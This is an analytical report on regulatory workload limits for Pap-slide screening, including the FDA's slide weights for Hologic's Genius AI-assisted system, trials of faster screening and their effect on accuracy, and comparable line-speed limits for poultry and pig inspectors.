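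| Type of review | FDA's estimate from the trials | Time allowed by the 2010 weights | Average measured by Renshaw and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected fields only | 1.35 minutes | 2.4 minutes | 3.0 minutes |
| Selected fields, then the whole slide | 6.15 minutes | 7.2 minutes | 5.6 minutes |

The half-slide weight was too low for these slides, because a cytotechnologist who spent three minutes on each could read only 160 in eight hours, not the 200 the formula allows. The weight of one and a half was higher than necessary, because the full search added an average of only 2.6 minutes. This supports the people who told Bredt that a second look goes faster.

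For an ordinary mix of slides, the two errors nearly cancel out. If 22 percent of the slides need full review, the measured times imply a maximum of about 134 slides in eight hours, and the formula allows 139. The formula allows too many slides mainly when few need full review. At 10 percent, it allows 167, but the measured times imply a maximum of 147.

In a second part of the study, ten cytotechnologists each read the same 20 slides and took about a minute longer per slide on average. Nearly every slide that needed only a field-of-view review took more than 2.4 minutes. These slides averaged about 4.1 minutes each, so a cytotechnologist could screen 117 of them in eight hours. Twenty slides are too few to set a new limit, and they may have been harder than usual, but the result shows how much a limit based on average times depends on which slides researchers choose.

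Cytotechnologists spent about 60 percent of their time on work other than looking through the microscope when a slide needed only a field-of-view review. This may explain why the FDA's calculation gave the same time for ten fields as for 22. It also makes the weight harder to interpret. Two laboratories could lawfully read the same number of slides, but one with slow software might use most of the 2.4 minutes on record-keeping, while one with better software could give the cytotechnologist longer to look at the cells.

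The CDC's timing study covered 102 cytotechnologists on three systems, including an updated ThinPrep microscope that the FDA had approved without new workload trials. Gutierrez reported that the median time for a full manual review was close to the 4.8 minutes per slide implied by the federal limit of 100 slides. He added that the limit might have to change if regulators based it on the 75th percentile, to allow for slower readings.

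He proposed replacing the fixed weights with personal ones. Each cytotechnologist would start with the median times from the CDC study. The imaging system would then adjust her weights based on her performance over the previous two to four weeks and count her slides automatically. This would avoid applying one average to people who work at very different speeds and remove the hand calculations that laboratories often got wrong.

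A weight that depends on reading time could reward haste, because someone who rushes for two weeks would get a lower weight and could then read even more slides. Gutierrez suggested limiting this effect by keeping the weights within a range, such as the 40th to the 75th percentile of the study's times. A safer version would also lower a weight only for people whose missed abnormalities had not increased, but the numbers in the 10 percent review are so small that a few weeks would be far too short to tell. The FDA was still using fixed weights when it authorized its next screening system in 2024.

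### An AI system at half a slide per case

Hologic's Genius Digital Diagnostics System, which the FDA authorized in January 2024, photographs the whole slide and uses a neural network to choose the cells most likely to matter. It shows these to the cytotechnologist in a gallery of five rows of six images. Four rows are mainly for abnormal cells and cells that show whether the sample is adequate, and the fifth is for infections. The cytotechnologist can call up six more images per row and view any part of the whole-slide image.

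The screener must look at the entire gallery because the system does not rank the images. If she is still uncertain, she has to examine the glass slide under a microscope. The network does not learn from the slides it processes after authorization, so the version in use is the same one used in the trials.

The FDA kept the 2010 weights. A case that the cytotechnologist reads on Genius counts as half a slide, and one she also examines in full on glass counts as one and a half. She can read 200 cases a day if none of them needs the microscope. In the agency's second example, 180 cases read only on screen count as 90 slides and six read both on screen and in full on glass count as nine, for a total of 99.

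A screener who reviews 200 cases in eight hours has 144 seconds for each. If she looks only at the 30 main images in each case, she has 4.8 seconds per image and sees 6,000 images in a day.

The formula has no separate weight for searching the entire slide on the screen. A cytotechnologist who distrusts the gallery and works through the whole image may do nearly as much searching as in a full manual review, but the case still counts as half a slide. With the older machines, a full search adds one slide to the count wherever it takes place. *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), Hologic's instructions for users, states that the company has not evaluated the system's performance when someone reviews the whole image without the gallery.

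The FDA justified the half-slide weight by citing Hologic's clinical study, in which cytotechnologists read cases accurately and more efficiently than by full manual review. The study covered 1,994 slides at four laboratories. At each laboratory, three teams of one cytotechnologist and one pathologist read the same slides by hand, then with the ThinPrep Imaging System, and finally with Genius, with at least two weeks between rounds. An expert panel decided the correct diagnosis.

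With Genius, the teams correctly identified 81.5 percent of high-grade lesions and cancers, compared with 74.0 percent by hand. They also raised more false alarms. Specificity, the share of cases without high-grade lesions or cancer that they correctly judged to have neither, fell from 97.2 to 94.8 percent.

Nearly all of the gain in sensitivity came from one laboratory, where sensitivity rose from 54.4 percent by hand to 83.8 percent with Genius. Across the other three laboratories, sensitivity was 80.1 percent by hand and 80.7 percent with Genius, and at one of them it fell from 87.4 to 77.5 percent. The study is therefore better evidence that Genius can match manual reading overall than that it will improve a particular laboratory's results.

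If the network leaves the abnormal cells out of the gallery, a cytotechnologist who relies on the images can miss the disease, and a lower daily limit would not help. Hologic tested this with 30 abnormal slides, each scanned nine times, and three cytotechnologists found at least one abnormal image in every gallery. But 30 slides are too few to rule out that the gallery fails on as many as one abnormal slide in ten.

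### What the Genius timing study can show

Hologic also recorded how long the 12 cytotechnologists in the clinical study spent on each case. Their median times ranged from 46 to 148 seconds. The company found that differences in median time accounted for only 0.3 percent of the variation in their sensitivity for all abnormal results, including the mildest category of doubtful cells.

Speed was a poor guide to accuracy among these cytotechnologists. The fastest, with a median of 46 seconds, found 92.3 percent of the abnormal cases and correctly passed 93.8 percent of the normal ones. The slowest found 98.0 percent of the abnormal cases but correctly passed only 72.6 percent of the normal ones. The one who found the smallest share of abnormal cases, 81.3 percent, had a median of 116 seconds.

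A laboratory cannot infer from that how accurate the same people would be if they worked faster. An experienced cytotechnologist may be both quick and accurate, while a less skilled colleague may take longer and still miss more. Such differences in skill can hide a real loss of accuracy from working faster. To measure that loss, Hologic would have had to test each person at several speeds.

Twelve people are also too few to rule out a fairly strong relationship. With so small a sample, a correlation near zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to +0.6, so the study could easily have missed a tendency for slower readers to find more disease.

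Between 31 and 39 percent of the study's cases were abnormal, far more than in routine work, so the study, like the proficiency test, could not show whether people become careless after a long run of normal cases. The comparison also combined mild and serious abnormalities, so a reader could do well on the total while missing more of the serious ones.

The study did not test full days at the maximum, which is its most important gap as evidence for a daily limit. Each cytotechnologist read about 500 cases, or two and a half days' work at 200 a day, and Hologic notes that they were not working on the study full-time. Their times can show how quickly a person reads one case, but not how accurately she would read the 200th of the day.

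The median is also the wrong average for setting a daily limit, because it doesn't reflect how long the slowest cases take, and a few of those can take up a large part of the day. For one cytotechnologist with a median of 104 seconds, the slowest 5 percent of cases took at least 644 seconds each, enough to add about 32 seconds to her mean time per case. Eleven of the 12 medians were below 144 seconds, which makes the half-slide weight look cautious, but the published medians are not enough to check it. The weight may still be about right, since ordinary work has fewer abnormal cases and probably fewer of these delays.

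Hologic concluded that Genius reduces screening time without affecting diagnostic performance. The timing table doesn't show how much time the system saves, because it gives no manual times for the same slides. The FDA's choice of one half is easier to defend as a continuation of its 2010 rule than as a result of this study. To use weighted counts for other kinds of AI review, regulators would need evidence from full working days.

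### The 2026 request for comments on AI

On July 16, 2026, CMS and the CDC asked the public how to update the CLIA regulations, most of which date from 1992. The six-page request covered subjects from breath tests to cybersecurity, and comments were due by September 14. The request proposed no rules, and the agencies did not commit to writing any.

Two of its topics concern software that helps interpret test results. *CMS Is Reopening the Boundary Between AI Medical-Device Software and Clinical Laboratories* (2026), an analysis by the consulting firm Innolitics, reports that under the first topic the agencies asked what part AI plays in interpreting "histopathology slides or results". Histopathology is the study of tissue, such as biopsies, so the question does not directly cover Pap tests. The agencies also asked how laboratories verify AI tools, image quality, computers and monitors, and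 whether the regulations should address automation, cloud analysis and AI in complex tests.

The second topic is companies that receive only data or images, never the patient's specimen. CMS wanted to know what these companies do and whether they need their own CLIA certificates. The answer could affect who has to count slides, because the slide limit and the inspections that enforce it apply to laboratories under CLIA. For cytology, the 1988 statute already largely answers the certificate question by requiring all screening to take place on the premises of a certified laboratory.

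The detailed summaries of the request by Innolitics and in Discoveries in Health Policy's *CMS RFI* (2026) do not mention workload, and they list no agency questions about the slide limit, the half-slide weight or the number of cases a person may review with AI. The most closely related questions are about verification. A laboratory could test an AI tool with staff who have plenty of time and then use it at 200 cases a day, so commenters could reasonably have asked for verification at the speed staff will actually work.

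Commenters could also use the general question about AI to address who should set the weights. A new screening system's weight now depends on the manufacturer's instructions and the FDA's review of that one product. CMS could instead require every manufacturer to run the same kind of workload trial, with full workdays and the usual proportion of abnormal slides, before a review using its system could count as less than a full manual review.

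## Whether lower workloads find more disease

Regulators set the 100-slide limit and the half-slide weight without measuring how accuracy changes when people read more slides in a day. In two small trials since then, cytotechnologists missed more abnormal slides when asked to read faster than usual. Other studies, which compared screeners who already had different workloads, have produced conflicting results.

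### The recommendation of 70 slides a day

In 2009 the American Society of Cytopathology asked a task force how many Pap slides a person could screen with machine assistance without losing accuracy. The pathologist Tarik Elsheikh led the task force, whose members included Ann Moriarty and R. Marshall Austin. Two years later it recommended that a laboratory's cytotechnologists average no more than 70 slides a day under the FDA's 2010 weights. The main US cytology societies endorsed the recommendation. In *American Society of Cytopathology workload recommendations for automated Pap test screening* (2013), Elsheikh, Austin and colleagues called the federal maximum of 100 "extremely high".

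The recommended 70 is in slide equivalents, so the number of actual slides is higher. In Elsheikh's example, a cytotechnologist screens 100 slides and must search 20 in full. Those 20 count as 30 and the other 80 count as 40, for a total of 70. With the same mix, the federal maximum allows 142 slides. The recommendation is also an average for the whole laboratory, so one person could exceed it if others screen fewer.

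The task force objected to manufacturers scaling up slide counts from short working days, as Elsheikh explained in a 2012 presentation to a federal advisory committee, *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening Task Force*. The highest average in the ThinPrep trial, 230 slides a day, was scaled up from the roughly 120 that one person read in 4.2 hours of screening a day. In the FocalPoint trial, nobody averaged more than five hours of screening a day.

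His timings also show how much a higher workload reduces the time spent looking at cells. Handling a slide and entering the result takes about 91 seconds, whatever the pace. At 200 slides in eight hours, a cytotechnologist has 144 seconds per slide, which leaves 53 seconds to look at the 22 fields that the ThinPrep machine selects. At 100 slides she has 288 seconds per slide, which leaves 197 seconds for looking, nearly four times as long.

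The task force also advised no more than seven hours of Pap screening a day, with two paid 15-minute breaks and half an hour for lunch. It recommended that cytotechnologists fully search at least 15 percent of machine-screened slides, or twice the percentage that the laboratory finds abnormal, whichever is greater. Without such a minimum, cytotechnologists can speed up by deciding that fewer slides need a full search, as they did in both trials.

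### Two trials of faster screening

*Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day Using the ThinPrep Imaging System* (Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick et al., 2010) reports a study of three cytotechnologists at an Indianapolis laboratory who read 9,667 slides over eight weeks. For the first three weeks they worked at their usual pace, and for the next three they read as fast as they felt was safe. For the last two weeks, the researchers asked each of them to read about 15 percent more than that. Colleagues rescreened every slide.

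Levi and colleagues ran a trial of the same design with three cytotechnologists using the FocalPoint system. Elsheikh presented the results to the committee. The table compares the first and last phases of each trial. The slide equivalents come from applying the FDA's weights to the averages.

| | ThinPrep, usual pace | ThinPrep, fastest phase | FocalPoint, usual pace | FocalPoint, fastest phase |
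|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 87.8 | 118.5 | 76.7 | 114.1 |
| Slide equivalents per day | 66 | 83 | 67 | 79 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Slides searched in full | 25.2% | 20.1% | 38% | 19% |
| Slides called abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% | 15.5% | 10.5% |
| Misses found on rescreening, relative to abnormal slides | 3.8% | 7.0% | 1% | 6.9% |

Both groups were still within the federal limit of 100 slide equivalents when their accuracy fell. In the last phase, the ThinPrep group reported screening for an average of 6.7 hours a day. The prorated federal maximum for that time is 83, though the hourly rates in the paper imply about 7.3 hours, which would raise the maximum to about 91. The ThinPrep group was therefore working at or a little below the fastest pace the law allows, and rescreening found nearly twice the share of misses as at their usual pace.

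These trials are better evidence than a comparison of fast and slow screeners because the researchers set the pace. When the three screeners in the ThinPrep trial worked at their usual pace, the fastest also called the most slides abnormal (11.7 percent), so a comparison between them might have suggested that speed did no harm. When that same screener went from 98 slides a day to 128, the figure fell to 8.5 percent, the largest drop in the group.

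The size of the overall drop is uncertain because two tables in the ThinPrep paper do not match. The counts for individual cytotechnologists add up to 267 abnormal slides out of 3,107 in the last phase, or 8.6 percent. The combined table lists 300, which would be 9.7 percent, not the 8.3 percent printed beside it. Chance alone would produce a drop from the first phase as large as the one observed about 2 percent of the time if the correct count is 267, but about a third of the time if it is 300, because the drop would then be smaller.

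Some of the lost findings may also have been false alarms. Most of the drop was in doubtful cells, the mildest category, which fell from 6.7 to 4.9 percent of slides. The share of these patients who tested positive for high-risk HPV rose from 47.6 to 58.6 percent. Elsheikh took this as a sign that the cytotechnologists had become less willing to call a slide abnormal and were missing real cases. But if the laboratory tested all of these patients, doubtful results with high-risk HPV fell only from 3.2 to 2.9 percent of slides, while those without it fell from 3.5 to 2.0 percent. Women without the virus have a low risk of cervical cancer, so most of the lost doubtful results probably mattered little.

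The rescreening is more direct evidence of missed disease, but it found only 11 misses in the first phase and 21 in the last. A difference that large would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time. Elsheikh and colleagues cited an estimate that rescreening catches 30 percent of errors, tripled both counts, and then found the difference statistically significant. That test is unsound because tripling the counts adds no observations. But tripling does roughly correct for the errors that rescreening missed, and it suggests that the true false-negative rate rose from about 10 percent to between 17 and 20 percent.

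That correction depends heavily on how well the colleagues rescreened. In *Automated Cytology Workload*, a comment to the same committee, Gill (2012) calculated that an apparent false-negative rate of 5 percent could mean a sensitivity of 90 percent if rescreening catches half the misses, or 80 percent if it catches a quarter. He described a laboratory that rescreened 200,000 slides in three months and found no errors by 33 of its 65 cytotechnologists. This seems more likely to reflect poor rescreening than error-free work by half the staff.

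The increase in misses was larger and statistically significant in the FocalPoint trial, which makes chance a less plausible explanation. But in both trials the fastest phase came last, and nobody returned to the usual pace to see whether accuracy recovered. The ThinPrep group also knew that colleagues would recheck every slide, which may have made them less careful. The trials support the claim that rushing increases misses, but with six people they cannot establish the best workload for cytotechnologists in general.

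### Screeners with different workloads

Other researchers measured accuracy during ordinary work, often with rapid prescreening, in which a colleague looks quickly over each slide before the full reading. The laboratory then checks how many of the abnormal slides found in the quick look were also found in the full reading.

Ellis, Renshaw and Dudding (2012), in *Individual estimated sensitivity and workload for manual screening of SurePath gynecologic cytology*, used this method for a year in a laboratory where 12 cytotechnologists read liquid-based slides by hand. The cytotechnologists' workloads ranged from 8 to 35 slides a day, so even the busiest read only about a third of the US maximum. The less busy half had an estimated sensitivity of 98.3 percent and the busier half 95.7 percent, which means the busier half missed about two and a half times as large a share of abnormal slides.

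Nobody assigned these workloads, so the two halves may have differed in skill. A daily total also does not show whether someone reads quickly or screens for more hours.

Deschenes, Renshaw and Auger (2008), in *Measuring the significance of workload on performance of cytotechnologists in gynecologic cytology*, used the same method for eight months and found that sensitivity varied between cytotechnologists, from 79.2 to 99 percent, but not with their workload. They also compared months, and individuals did about as well at their highest workloads as at their lowest. Comparing people with themselves removes differences in skill, so on this point the study is stronger than the one by Ellis and colleagues. It could still have missed a small effect, and its conclusion applies only to the workloads in that laboratory.

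Rapid prescreening is also a crude check that found only 41.9 percent of abnormal slides in the study by Deschenes and colleagues. Slides with very few abnormal cells are the ones a hurried person is most likely to miss, and both readers can miss them.

Renshaw, who took part in both studies, later reviewed the evidence with Elsheikh. Their paper, *Predicting screening sensitivity from workload in gynecologic cytology* (2011), concluded that sensitivity in manual screening begins to fall at workloads as low as 30 slides a day, and that differences between people are probably large. A limit of 30 would more than triple the staff needed at the federal maximum. Ellis and colleagues found a difference of 2.6 percentage points between busy and less busy screeners, while Deschenes and colleagues found a gap of almost 20 points between the best and worst. Within the range of workloads they studied,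 differences between individual screeners seem to matter more than workload.

Elsheikh's summary of earlier studies of machine-assisted screening found that cytotechnologists who screened between 60 and 103 slides a day detected more high-grade lesions with the ThinPrep system than by hand, but those who screened more than 103 did not. Most of these studies compared laboratories with different patients and staff, and some did not measure misses well. *Concordance between original screening and final diagnosis using imager vs. manual screen* (Pacheco, Conley and colleagues, 2008) compared about 157,000 cases from before and after a laboratory adopted the system. It measured agreement between cytotechnologists and pathologists, which captures few missed lesions because a pathologist rarely sees a slide that a cytotechnologist has wrongly passed.

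The time of day may matter as well as the total number of slides. *Imaging systems, workload limits, and screening accuracy* (Lane, 2011) describes an eight-month study of four cytotechnologists by Elsheikh's group. Two of them found significantly fewer abnormal cases in the afternoon, when they also read faster. The study cannot separate fatigue from haste, since a tired person may hurry to finish. Alberto Gutierrez of the FDA said his agency had also found significantly lower performance in the afternoon, according to the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Advisory Committee's *Summary Report* (2012).

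*Trends in Cervical Cytology Screening and Reporting Practices* (Crothers, Darragh and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey in which 544 of 573 laboratories did not restrict screening to one part of the shift in 2010.

### Counting abnormal slides instead of all slides

Renshaw and Elsheikh found that sensitivity with the ThinPrep system depended more closely on the number of abnormal slides a person read than on the total. Sensitivity began to fall at about seven abnormal slides a day, which they calculated by multiplying the daily workload by the share of slides that were abnormal. That corresponds to a workload of about 70 slides a day if 10 percent are abnormal, or 140 if 5 percent are.

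This looks like the source of the task force's 70, but the units differ. Elsheikh told the committee that all the workload studies had counted each slide as one, whereas the task force's 70 slide equivalents amount to about 100 slides. A laboratory where 10 percent of slides are abnormal could follow the task force's advice and still give each screener ten abnormal slides a day. The two trials support the figure of 70 better, because both groups averaged 66 or 67 slide equivalents before anyone asked them to speed up.

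Birdsong (2012), in *Determining Workload with GYN Cytology Automated Screening Devices*, warned the committee that nobody had tested the adjusted measure prospectively, at very high workloads, or in groups of patients with a lot of disease. A legal limit based on the adjusted measure would also allow a cytotechnologist who overlooks abnormal slides to read more, because she would report a lower abnormal rate. The task force called the measure promising but wanted further studies.

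Changes in who gets a Pap test make the right slide limit harder to find. Birdsong expected HPV vaccination to make abnormal slides rarer and noted that people may get worse at detecting abnormalities as these become less common. The adjusted measure would then allow more slides a day just as it became harder to stay alert. British laboratories use cytology to sort samples that have already tested positive for HPV, according to *Digital cytology in cervical screening* (2026), a position paper from the Institute of Biomedical Science. Abnormal slides should be much more common among these samples, so British screeners need more time per slide but have less trouble staying alert.

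### Digital screening since 2024

Research on digital systems has not settled the question. *Digital cytology part 2* (Kim, Sundling and colleagues, 2024), a review for another American Society of Cytopathology task force, noted a lack of peer-reviewed data from real laboratories. Hologic's study of its Genius system did not test anyone at more than one pace.

The British Association for Cytopathology's *New study highlights the potential of AI-assisted digital cytology* describes a more recent modelling study, published in *BMJ Open*, in which AI-assisted reading would cut the staff time for reviewing and reporting slides in England by almost 70 percent. Staff and pathologists would still make the final decisions. A laboratory could use the saved time to give people longer on difficult cases or to give each person more cases. Finding out how many cases they could safely take on would require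 a trial like the two described above, with assigned workloads and full rescreening.

### What the cap achieved and what it cost

Moriarty and Austin credited the slide limit with improving cytology, but neither they nor the task force cited a comparison of missed cases before and after the limit took effect. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret because the 1992 rules also introduced individual performance reviews, and laboratories later adopted liquid-based slides and HPV tests.

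The cap's effect has to be inferred from other evidence. In the two trials, misses rose when people read 35 to 49 percent more slides. Laboratories that had quotas of more than 200 slides a day therefore very probably found more disease once the limit was 100. The cap would have changed little in a laboratory where nobody had read more than 80 a day.

*Effect of the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988* (1992), a simulation study of cervical cancer in *Medical Care*, weighed the benefit of greater accuracy against the harm from higher prices. The study modeled the whole package of quality rules, especially proficiency testing, so its results do not isolate the effect of the slide limit. If the rules lowered the false-negative rate from 15 to 5 percent without affecting access, they would prevent 66 invasive cancers per 100,000 women screened. Under moderate assumptions about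 women skipping the test because it cost more, the benefit fell to 11 per 100,000 eligible women.

Even the estimate of 11 depended on the optimistic assumption that ordinary laboratories would become as accurate as the best ones. *The Papanicolaou Smear* (1996), a review for family doctors, put the false-negative rate in the best laboratories at 5 percent or more. If the benefit is proportional to the improvement and prices rise just as much, reducing the false-negative rate from 15 to about 7 percent would prevent no cancers overall. Depending on the assumptions, the rules could greatly reduce or greatly increase the number of cancers, especially among uninsured women and those at high risk. The researchers recommended delaying the rules until better data were available.

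The same trade-off applies to a limit of 70. A laboratory whose staff all work at the federal maximum would need about 43 percent more screening time to comply, but most laboratories would need much less. In the survey by Crothers and colleagues, the median pace was 9 slides an hour, and about three-quarters of laboratories reported 10 or fewer, a pace that reaches 70 slides in seven hours. Mainly the fastest laboratories would need the extra time. Each laboratory counted equally in the survey, whether it handled a few hundred Pap tests a year or more than a million, so the fastest ones may read a large share of the country's slides.

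In February 2012, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Advisory Committee accepted that a lower limit for machine-assisted screening might improve quality, but warned that it could also delay results, raise costs and affect access to testing. It did not endorse a specific limit.

### Whether 100 is too high or too low

The evidence that accuracy begins to fall at 30 slides a day supports the laboratory directors who thought 100 was too many for anybody, but by that standard 70 is too many as well. Any workload involves some loss of accuracy, so whoever sets the limit must decide how much to accept in return for cheaper and faster tests. The two trials give a reason to stay well below 100 in machine-assisted screening, since accuracy fell at about 80 slide equivalents.

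Other directors called the number arbitrary. Birdsong agreed that no robust data supported it, but added that laboratories clearly needed some limit. Deschenes and colleagues also measured a wide range of sensitivity, so a few people could probably read more than 100 slides and still outperform slower readers.

The directors' other argument, that some people work better above 100 slides because they get into a rhythm, is weaker. In interviews after the ThinPrep trial, the cytotechnologists said switching to other kinds of slide would have broken their momentum, so they felt something like a rhythm. But they also said they sometimes could not tell whether yeast they remembered was on the current slide or one from two slides earlier. A laboratory that wants to let someone exceed 100 should first have to show, by rescreening their slides, that they stay as accurate at the higher speed, an option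 federal law does not offer.

Another objection is that the limit predates automated screening, which could justify either a higher or a lower number. The cytotechnologists' professional society, ASCT, used this objection to ask for flexible rules. But its *Workload Recommendation On Automated Pap Test Screening* (2012) also called 100 too high for automated Pap screening and suggested that 70 might be more appropriate. The society wanted a comprehensive study first, covering different types of laboratory and the time staff spend on data entry and breaks. Gill thought almost any lower limit would be an improvement but advised against making one absolute, because future technology might let people read more slides without losing accuracy.

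FDA officials were less worried, telling the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Advisory Committee that their studies had found no difference in accuracy between manual and machine-assisted screening. That finding supports using the machines, but it does not address the objection that people become less accurate when they use them at higher speeds.

The federal maximum has not changed since. The New York State Department of Health has proposed raising the state's limit to 100 slides, but the proposal cites no study of accuracy. As a safeguard for new technology, it would keep reviews every three months, instead of every six, during a screener's first year with a machine-assisted system.

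### When a maximum becomes a target

Some employers appear to treat 100 slides as a performance target, although federal rules forbid this. William Crabtree, who directed a cytotechnologist training program in Indiana, told the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Advisory Committee about someone whose laboratory had threatened to dismiss them for failing to reach its upper screening rate. He also said such stories were discouraging people from applying to his program. These are anecdotes, and a committee member said nobody had presented data on laboratories breaking the limit. But a count of violations would not reveal this problem, because a laboratory can push everyone toward 100 slides without exceeding the limit.

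Crothers and colleagues found that 90 percent of laboratories reported speeds of 12 or fewer slides an hour. If most laboratories used the maximum as a target, their reported speeds should instead cluster around 12.5. However, the laboratories did not all count slides the same way, and only 35 of the 621 that stated their type were national or corporate laboratories. Elsheikh told the committee that the large commercial laboratories read most of the country's Pap tests and set higher targets than others.

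Employers can also set targets under another name. Elsheikh wrote in 2015 that some laboratories gave cytotechnologists productivity "expectations". He explained that people did not usually consider these illegal because the laboratory set them individually and did not require a minimum number of slides each day.

In the ThinPrep trial, Elsheikh and colleagues told the three cytotechnologists that the figures for the last phase were expectations and that there was no minimum. The cytotechnologists treated the figures as a quota anyway, and two used timers to keep up the pace. They stopped checking the area around the selected fields, dismissed subtle signs that would normally have led them to search the whole slide, and avoided discussing difficult cases because it took too long. They felt guilty about giving less thought to patients, and said they could not work that way routinely.

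The two faster phases lasted only five weeks. An employee whose manager tracks her daily total all year has more reason to take the same shortcuts. A lower cap would limit how much work an employer could demand of her, but it could also become a target. The task force tried to avoid this by recommending an average for the laboratory, though a manager could still expect 70 from everyone.

The advisory committee preferred to change how laboratories set individual limits. It recommended standard criteria for setting each person's maximum, partly to discourage treating the legal maximum as the expected workload. The regulation still leaves each person's maximum to their supervisor.

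## Numerical limits on meat inspectors, pharmacists and remote operators

Federal rules also limit how fast carcasses may pass a meat inspector, and North Carolina's pharmacy board has used a threshold of 150 prescriptions a shift. Some regulators limit how many driverless vehicles or drones one person may supervise remotely at once. These limits differ from the cytology cap in what they count and who enforces them, and industry pressure has weakened several of them.

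### Birds per minute

US law requires a government inspector to examine every chicken carcass after slaughter. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, limits how many birds per minute may pass its inspectors. FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Rates for Young Chicken and Turkey Establishments* (2026), a proposal to raise the limit, says that each maximum reflects the time an inspector needs to examine each bird.

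The time an inspector has for each bird depends on how much of the work the plant does first. Under an older system, four inspectors look for defects on a line of up to 140 birds a minute, so each checks up to 35 birds a minute and has 1.7 seconds per bird. In 2014 FSIS added the New Poultry Inspection System, in which plant employees remove bad carcasses and trim the others before the birds reach a single inspector at the end of the line. The limit for this line is also 140 birds a minute, which gives the inspector 0.43 seconds per bird. The proposal, published on February 19, 2026, would raise that limit to 175 birds a minute, or 0.34 seconds per bird.

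Defects on a chicken are much easier to see than a few abnormal cells. Sorting leaves the inspector fewer defects to find, but an inspector who rarely sees one may stop expecting them, as a cytotechnologist can after a long run of normal slides. The poultry limit restricts speed but sets no daily total, so it does little about fatigue.

FSIS originally wanted a limit of 175 birds per minute for the new system, based on a pilot project in 20 chicken plants. After reading the public comments, it chose 140 because it wanted to see how other plants managed. It gave the pilot plants waivers to continue at up to 175. The National Chicken Council's *NCC Comments to FSIS Docket No. FSIS 2025 0012* (2026) calls the pilot a success and says carcass contamination steadily decreased during it.

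The council, which represents chicken producers, petitioned FSIS in 2017 to let plants run at any speed at which they could control contamination. FSIS refused in January 2018 but offered waivers to additional plants with good records, letting them run at up to 175 birds a minute. The waivers had begun as an exception for a small pilot, but by 2024, before FSIS proposed to change the rule, plants with waivers produced 33 percent of the country's young chickens.

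FSIS based its proposal partly on a commissioned study by L. A. Cox, who analyzed 97 plants from July 2018 to July 2019. *Salmonella* and violations of food safety rules were not significantly more common in plants with waivers. However, a plant needed good *Salmonella* results to get a waiver, so those plants may have been better run from the start. Several of them also ran at only 140 to 160 birds a minute.

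The study is also weak evidence about how well inspectors perform, because they cannot see *Salmonella*. A plant could keep bacteria under control while its inspector missed more of the visible defects. FSIS inspectors away from the line check for such defects by re-examining samples of ten birds for fecal contamination and signs of serious disease. Comparing the results of these checks at different line speeds in the same plants would test the limit better.

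A second study, finished in January 2025, looked at the plants' own workers. Forty percent reported work-related pain, but the rate was no higher in faster plants. The risk of injury depended more on how many chicken parts each worker handled per minute, and plants could keep that number down by adding staff. Adding staff does not help the inspector under the new system, because only one inspector stands at the end of the line and has to examine 25 percent more birds if the line moves 25 percent faster.

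Enforcement is simpler than in cytology, where each laboratory keeps its own tally of slides. The inspector in charge measures the speed at which birds pass the inspection station and can order the plant to slow down. This official works for the government, is at the plant every day and earns nothing from a faster line.

The chicken industry's current argument is mostly about competition. The National Chicken Council's *NCC Submits Comments Supporting USDA Proposal to Increase Chicken Line Speeds* (2026) describes 140 birds per minute as one of the world's most restrictive limits and reports that the European Union, the United Kingdom and Canada have eliminated mandatory caps. This comparison is relevant to the cost of the limit, but it does not show how many defects inspectors in those places miss.

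### Pigs per hour

Under the traditional rules for pigs, the maximum line speed depends on the number of inspectors. The table gives the standards from eCFR's *Post-Mortem Inspection* for market hogs on lines with at least three inspectors. The last two columns are calculated from the maximum speeds.

| Maximum pigs per hour | Inspectors required | Pigs per inspector per hour | Seconds per pig at the carcass station |
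|---|---|---|---|
| 506 | 3 | 169 | 7.1 |
| 540 | 4 | 135 | 6.7 |
| 859 | 5 | 172 | 4.2 |
| 1,022 | 6 | 170 | 3.5 |
| 1,106 | 7 | 158 | 3.3 |

The number of pigs per inspector stays fairly steady as the line gets faster because the standards add inspectors, but only at the stations for heads and internal organs. One person still examines every carcass, with less than half as much time for each at the highest speed. The rules require inspectors to rotate between stations to even out the workload, but rotation does not increase the time available for each carcass.

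In a plant with one inspector, the hourly limit depends partly on how far the inspector has to walk. The maximum is 140 market hogs an hour if the inspector walks no more than five feet between stations for each pig, and 78 if the distance is 96 to 100 feet. A mirror that helps the inspector see the carcass raises the limit of 140 to 150. The cytology rule handles other duties more simply, by excluding them from screening time.

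FSIS created the New Swine Slaughter Inspection System in 2019, in which plant employees do more of the sorting, as with chickens. In the final rule, FSIS described "revoking maximum line speeds" as a way to remove unnecessary obstacles to innovation. Plants that joined could run faster than 1,106 pigs an hour if they kept contamination under control.

The United Food and Commercial Workers union sued, and on March 31, 2021, a federal court in Minnesota struck down the part of the rule that removed the speed limit. According to FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Under the New Swine Slaughter Inspection System (NSIS)* (2026), the agency had invited comments on worker safety and then failed to consider them. The court restored the limit because of this flaw in how FSIS made its decision, and did not find that inspectors miss more disease above 1,106 pigs an hour.

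The limit returned on June 30, 2021. From March 2022, FSIS gave six plants waivers to run at maximum speeds between 1,206 and 1,450. A study of 574 workers at these plants found that the faster speeds raised the risk of muscle and joint injuries at one plant and lowered it or had no effect at the other five. In February 2026, FSIS proposed removing the numerical limit again for plants in the new system.

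To assess food safety, FSIS compared violations at the six plants with those at traditional plants during two periods, May 2020 to June 2021 and March 2022 to February 2025. The six plants mostly had fewer violations, but they had no speed limit in the first period and waivers from the limit in the second. The comparison omits the eight months in between, when the same plants had to stay at or below 1,106 hogs an hour. Including those months would have let FSIS compare each plant with and without the limit, although eight months may be too short to detect a small difference.

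The pilot that supported the 2019 rule is not much better evidence. Its five pig plants ran at 885 to 1,295 pigs an hour in 2013, with an estimated average of 1,099, just below the limit that FSIS later removed. At least one plant exceeded the limit, but the average results provide little evidence about inspection at 1,450 pigs an hour.

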